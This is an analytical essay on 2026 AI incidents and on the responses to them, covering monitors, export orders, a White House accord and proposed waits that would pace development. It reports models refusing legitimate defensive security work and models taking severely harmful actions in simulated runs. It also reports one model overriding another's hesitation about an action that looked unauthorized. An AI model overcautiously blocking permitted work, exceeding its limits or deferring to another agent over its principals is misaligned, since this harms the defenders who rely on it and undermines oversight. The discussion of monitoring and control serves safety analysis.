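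During the July attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the intrusion with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards made them refuse much of the work, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A government order can also leave defenders without an AI tool. According to Tom's Hardware, American export controls had kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June. AI companies could reduce refusals by vetting security teams in advance, much as agencies could have negotiated data-sharing agreements before they needed to check identities in 2020.

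It would be worse if the AI did the work badly or caused damage itself. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. But defending a network involves many of the same skills as attacking one, and a hospital could not accept a rate anywhere near 30 percent.

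Defending models might also follow bad instructions from other models. In the OpenAI case, one model hesitated because an action looked unauthorized, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. An attacker who could post convincing messages might redirect a whole team of AI defenders.

The most practical answer is to use several different kinds of checks. As with Operation Warp Speed's choice of several vaccine technologies, a flaw in one is less likely to defeat them all. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviors that its after-the-fact monitor missed, and the classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have stopped all three main incidents. But Anthropic built the live monitors after it had seen the incidents, so their performance against unexpected behavior is still unproven.

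### Who could order a response?

The US government can stop a model's release quickly. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic suspended the models entirely for several weeks to comply, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, Fortune (2026) reports. But these measures restricted finished products, and much of a takeoff could happen inside a company before it released anything.

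The White House accord of 29 September went further into the companies' own practices. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The six rivals signed 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is fast for any agreement, but the commitments are voluntary.

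A binding law would take longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes that many of the new members want strict AI rules, but the president prefers light regulation and could veto any bill. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as a reason to compromise on modest rules. Compromise could improve the law but probably wouldn't speed up its passage.

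Secrecy slows decisions as well. Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack on 27 July. OpenAI added seven bullet points the next day and published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after admitting that its models were responsible. Investigations take time, but until the company publishes its findings, officials have to rely on what it chooses to tell them. Placing outside evaluators inside companies would help, because they could see warnings at the same time as the staff.

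Rivalry between the United States and China gives each country a reason to keep developing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argues against stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He supports export controls and the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help both countries recognize incidents sooner, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic, but it would not limit what either country builds.

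Fear of a rival could also push a society to build AI faster rather than defend against it. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), by the economist Sebastien Laye, proposed that the government set targets, coordinate computing power and fund ambitious projects to build an automated AI researcher within a year. It also called for better security against spies. In most of the earlier cases, fear sped up the defense and left the threat's own pace unchanged, whereas a program like Laye's would shorten the takeoff.

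Public willingness may matter less than it did for vaccines, at least for measures inside the laboratories. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a small number of people could deploy a new safeguard, as a few engineers did with automatic updates in 2008. The public would matter more if voters had to support a law that delayed products they wanted.

### Lengthening the takeoff instead

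If defenders cannot work much faster, they could still gain time by slowing AI development. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

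The letter asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. It said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that a company that slows alone loses its lead, so each has a reason to continue even though all of them might be safer if they slowed together. The tools would therefore have to let each company confirm that the others had slowed too.

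Amodei's November essay outlines a more specific proposal, a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would include measures to control the pace of development. One measure would make a company wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

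Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei said the delay helped the company shift staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Over 100 people reportedly moved to safety work, and Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

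The waiting period would restrict only research on AI capabilities, so a company could still use its new model to test safeguards or repair software. That would give defenders an advantage that a general ban on the model would not. But defensive work is hard to separate from capabilities research, because a better tool for finding software faults also helps the people who write training code.

The wait would lengthen a takeoff by less than its full duration, since researchers would keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays progress by

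*w* × (1 − 1/*k*).

The table assumes six generations of models. The middle column assumes that each new model doubles the speed of research, and the last column assumes that all research stops during each wait.

| Wait for each model | Total delay if each model doubles research speed | Total delay if research stops |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 42 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 360 days |
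| 90 days | 270 days | 540 days |

The 84-day figure comes from Häggström's (2026) *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, which calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop, even if its competitors don't. Anthropic's answer is that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads (The Irish Times, June 2026). A badly coordinated slowdown could even reduce safety if less careful developers kept going.

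Anthropic has a commercial interest in that answer, and critics can point out that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before while Amodei called for restraint. The argument still holds if Anthropic's rivals are close behind and less careful. But it does not address raising awareness, the second half of the "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" position that Häggström supports. A dramatic act by a leading company might shorten everyone else's recognition time, though nobody has tested this. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

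### What would fit in a 60-to-90-day wait?

The next table compares the wait with stages from the 2026 incidents and from earlier mobilizations.

| Stage | Time taken | Fits in 14 days | Fits in 60 days | Fits in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops tests after OpenAI's disclosure | 2 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DNS patch, coverage | 1–2 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallpox vaccination in 1947, coverage | 18 days | No | Yes | Yes |
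| Anthropic secures and restarts its internal tests | Up to 39 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic reassesses its incidents | 48 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2026 incident, recognition | About 8 weeks | No | Barely | Yes |
| England's lockdown, recognition | 66 days | No | No | Yes |
| DNS patch, build | 14 weeks | No | No | No |
| COVID-19 vaccines, recognition | 4 months | No | No | No |
| MRAP vehicles, build | 5 months | No | No | No |

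The proposed wait is long enough to examine a new model and fix the systems around it. A 14-day wait that began with Anthropic's search on 23 July would have ended on 6 August, when the company's published view was still that its incidents were mostly operational failures. A 60-day wait would have ended on 21 September, 12 days after the company revised that view.

Even 90 days would be too short to build most defenses for the rest of society. The DNS patch, one of the fastest repairs in the record, took about a week longer than that. But defenders could continue their work from one wait to the next. If each model doubled research speed, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add six to nine months, which is about as long as a typical build but shorter than the 17 months that leaders typically took to decide.

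A fixed number of days also gives a company little reason to finish the safety work before the wait ends. Anthropic avoided this problem during its security push in April by setting strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its normal work. It has similarly promised to delay training its next model past January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Under Amodei's proposed law, a government agency could make that decision for every company.
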